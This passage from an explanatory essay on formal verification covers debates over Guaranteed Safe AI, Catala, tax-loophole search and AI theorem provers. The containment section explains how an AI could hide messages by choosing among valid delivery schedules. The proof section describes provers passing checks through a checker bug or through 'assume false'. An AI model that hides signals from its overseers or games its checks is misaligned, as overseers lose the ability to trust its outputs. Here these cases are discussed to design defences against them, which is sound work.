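The more substantial dispute is about how accurate a world model has to be. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson says a verifier would have to simulate several years of activity in a human body's 36 trillion cells to predict whether a new virus is harmful. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

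*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, answers that verification doesn't require predicting the course of an illness. A verifier could compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells to check whether the virus could get in. If it can't, it won't infect anyone. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, much as the reservoir's verifier rejects some safe plans.

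This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for precision, but the check must never miss a protein that lets a virus in, and nobody has shown that chemists can guarantee this. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, had already said that such proposals call for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The check also leaves out other harms, so a sequence that codes for a toxin, or for a virus that attacks wheat, could pass.

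Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. This guarantee is much easier to specify, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous variant that isn't on the list.

Some properties may be impossible to state usefully. Dickson's example is the requirement that a chatbot never misinform anyone. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and the verifier can't determine in advance where a user will post it. The defenders concede this case, as they consider natural language too open for formal safety specifications. They recommend the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

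Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI also want to use formal verification to contain AI systems that could exploit human psychology. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The defenders' best option is to restrict what the AI can communicate so that they don't need one. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet a specification, the AI can send 10 bits of hidden information by choosing one of them, and 100 such choices could carry a short message. If the verifier also demands proof that only one schedule qualifies, the AI can only give that schedule or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A tie-break, such as taking the first schedule in alphabetical order, would often make the answer unique. This method doesn't work for a request to write a speech.

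Dickson also expects any real-world guarantee to cover only a short time. The defenders reply that short guarantees can be useful if a simple backup system is ready to take over. Suppose the reservoir's backup can open the gates in an hour, and the open gates can release water faster than the river ever brings it. At most 180,000 cubic metres can arrive in an hour. The AI may therefore keep the gates closed for another hour whenever the reservoir has room for 360,000 cubic metres, enough for that hour and the hour it takes to open the gates. If the river runs at its ordinary 20 cubic metres per second, the AI can keep the gates closed for eight hours, even though the verifier would have rejected a fixed six-hour plan. The same system can monitor the river and open the gates early if the flow exceeds 50 cubic metres per second, though this helps only if the reservoir still has enough room.

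Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether the machine they have is the one described in the proof. The defenders propose cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but Ammann's thesis still lists this as an open problem.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Dickson thinks verification will make software and vehicles safer, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software. Both doubt that verification can replace other work on AI safety, and Hatfield-Dodds adds that systems restricted by verification would be uncompetitive with general-purpose AI. ARIA's experience partly supports him, since it dropped the idea that the most capable systems would soon operate only behind gatekeepers. Defenders can still point out that secure infrastructure would limit what a badly behaved AI could do, even if its developers never verified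 anything.

### Statutes as programs

Tax and benefit rules are a narrower domain, and part of their world model already exists as text. In 2021 Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into software. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each article beneath its text, so the lawyer can compare the two.

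Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. American tax law, for instance, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, but raises the limit to $500,000 for many married couples. In most programming languages, a programmer has to merge these provisions into one calculation, which is hard for a lawyer to check and easy to break when the law changes. The programming language Catala keeps them apart and lets the exception override the rule.

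This structure exposes some drafting errors. Suppose a city pays a contractor 50 euros for each pothole filled, except that it pays 70 on main roads and 60 in winter. Both exceptions apply to a pothole filled on a main road in January, and a Catala program reports a conflict unless the contract gives one priority. If the contract sets prices only for asphalt and concrete but the street is cobbled, the program reports that there is no price. Analysis tools can also search for such cases before anyone encounters them.

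Merigoux and his colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the official software. In 2024, Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux analysed a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules and found several ambiguous date calculations. For example, laws often count in months without specifying whether a month after 31 January is the end of February or the start of March, and an error of one day can decide whether someone qualifies.

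These defects are real, but most aren't loopholes, and a law can have a loophole without containing a contradiction or a gap. Congress's fuel credit would have translated perfectly into Catala, and the resulting program would have calculated a credit of 50 cents for every gallon of black liquor that the mills mixed with diesel.

### Searching tax law for profitable routes

To find loopholes of that kind, a program has to explore what taxpayers could do. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype and tested it on the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich, a scheme multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The prototype calculates the consequences of each plan from formal rules, whereas SocioHack relied on a language model to work them out.

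1. The researchers translated a selection of American, European, Irish, Dutch and Bermudan rules into a logic programming language, and labelled each with its legal source.
2. The program started with an American company that owned a patent. It could set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it once. Each licence passed 90% of the licensee's revenue to the patent's owner or main licensee.
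3. A search program tried many sequences of these steps, favouring those with higher profits after tax.
4. The researchers kept the plans in which the group did business in all four main countries. These plans were economically equivalent, so they should have left similar profits after tax. Large differences suggested loopholes.

The profits fell into distinct groups. Plans in the most profitable group used two Dutch provisions on payments to low-tax jurisdictions about 2.9 times each, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. These counts pointed to the Dutch half of the scheme but not the Irish half. To find the Irish half, the researchers used a program that learns logical rules from examples. It identified an Irish company managed from Bermuda that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to companies elsewhere.

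In this structure, a German subsidiary with revenue of $300 million pays $270 million to the Dutch company, which passes $243 million to the Irish one. Germany can tax only the remaining $30 million, and the Netherlands only $27 million. The rest goes to the Irish company, which Irish law treated as foreign because its managers were in Bermuda.

The learned description covered about 67% of the plans above the researchers' profit threshold, and about 83% of the plans it covered were above the threshold. This assumes that the published labels "sensitivity" and "specificity" are swapped, since the scores are consistent only if they are.

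The prototype rediscovered a known scheme. The researchers had chosen the relevant laws in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that it could find an unknown loophole among thousands of provisions. They consider translating legal text into formal rules the main obstacle, since even the larger language models they tried did not do this reliably enough.

Even with perfect translation, a program that can list every profitable route within its rules can't identify which ones the legislature meant to create. Fratrič and colleagues label a plan as avoidance if its profit after tax is high enough. This is reasonable in their example, because all the plans involve the same business. But a company also keeps more profit when it claims a research credit for research the legislature wanted.

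A designer can state part of a rule's purpose as an additional specification. For example, a city could require that no contractor can profit from a series of actions that leaves a road no better than before. A search for violations would then find that a contractor can make 3 euros by digging a hole and filling it. Digging costs 10 euros and filling costs 20, but the contractor can claim both the road payment of 25 euros and the water department's payment of 8 euros for an inspection opening. The search would also show that the road payment must be between 20 and 22 euros to make filling worn holes profitable without making it profitable to dig new ones.

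The city could go further and allow for any digging cost between 3 and 10 euros. The price could then be at most 15 euros, which is less than the cost of filling, so no price would work unless the water department also changed its rule. The city would learn this before signing the contract.

However, the search considers only the actions in its model. It would miss a contractor who sends heavy lorries down weak streets to break them up, unless somebody had listed that action.

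### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Even in mathematics, AI systems have passed formal checks without doing what people wanted. Specifications should be easiest to write there, because a theorem is an exact statement of what someone has to prove.

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave an AI theorem prover called Aristotle a formal statement of one of Paul Erdős's open problems, number 124 in an online collection. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. But the formal statement followed a version Erdős had published later, which left out a condition and was far easier than the problem he and his co-authors had originally posed. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the easier version followed quickly from a known result. Aristotle had proved what the specification required, and the omission had been in print for years before anyone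 noticed it.

Proof checkers can also fail. Earlier in 2025, users found that some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another AI theorem prover, had passed only because of a bug in the checker. The developers had used a version of Lean that accepted some incomplete proofs without the usual warning. This kind of error is especially risky if a developer trains a model by rewarding each accepted proof.

Some languages have a legitimate way to skip a proof. A Dafny program may contain the instruction "assume false", and since anything follows from a false statement, the checker will accept whatever comes after it. Programmers use such assumptions as temporary placeholders, so a developer who lets an AI write the whole file has to forbid them.

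These weaknesses have fairly good remedies. A separate, simple program can recheck the finished proof, confirm that the theorem is still the one the developer asked for, and list everything the proof assumes. Tegmark says checking can take as little as 300 lines of Python, which people can inspect themselves. These checks would not have helped with the Erdős problem, because the proof was valid and matched the statement Alexeev supplied.

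### Testing the specification

Researchers can test a specification, much as they test a program, by altering a correct output and checking whether the specification still accepts it. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 2, the correct output is 1, 2, 3. The specification also accepts "1, 2", "1, 1, 1" and an empty list, so it is too weak. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, rules out all three.

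A specification can also be too strong. If it requires each number to be larger than the one before, no program can meet it for the input 2, 2.

AI systems have found this work difficult. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports results from Verina, a benchmark for verified programming. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks and a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs. Proofs were clearly the main obstacle then, but if later models write them easily, a specification error rate near one half would matter much more.

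CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems covered in the same newsletter, measures how well a model translates a known requirement into a specification that matches a hidden one. The test is strict, but it works only where someone already has the right specification, so it can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

For a new system, people have to judge the specification themselves. Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than state a general rule. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For example, a city might be choosing between paying for every filled hole and paying only for holes recorded in the last survey. The AI could present the case of a hole that appeared beside a contractor's drill the day after the survey. An official could immediately say whether the city should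 pay for it, even without having thought about drills before.

This method works only if at least one candidate specification treats the case differently. If both specifications pay for every filled hole, the program will find no disagreement between them. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a company that realises it wants human approval for large refunds only after an AI agent has issued its first four-figure one. Comparing specifications would not have revealed this requirement if none of them mentioned approval, but a cap on refunds would have limited the company's loss.
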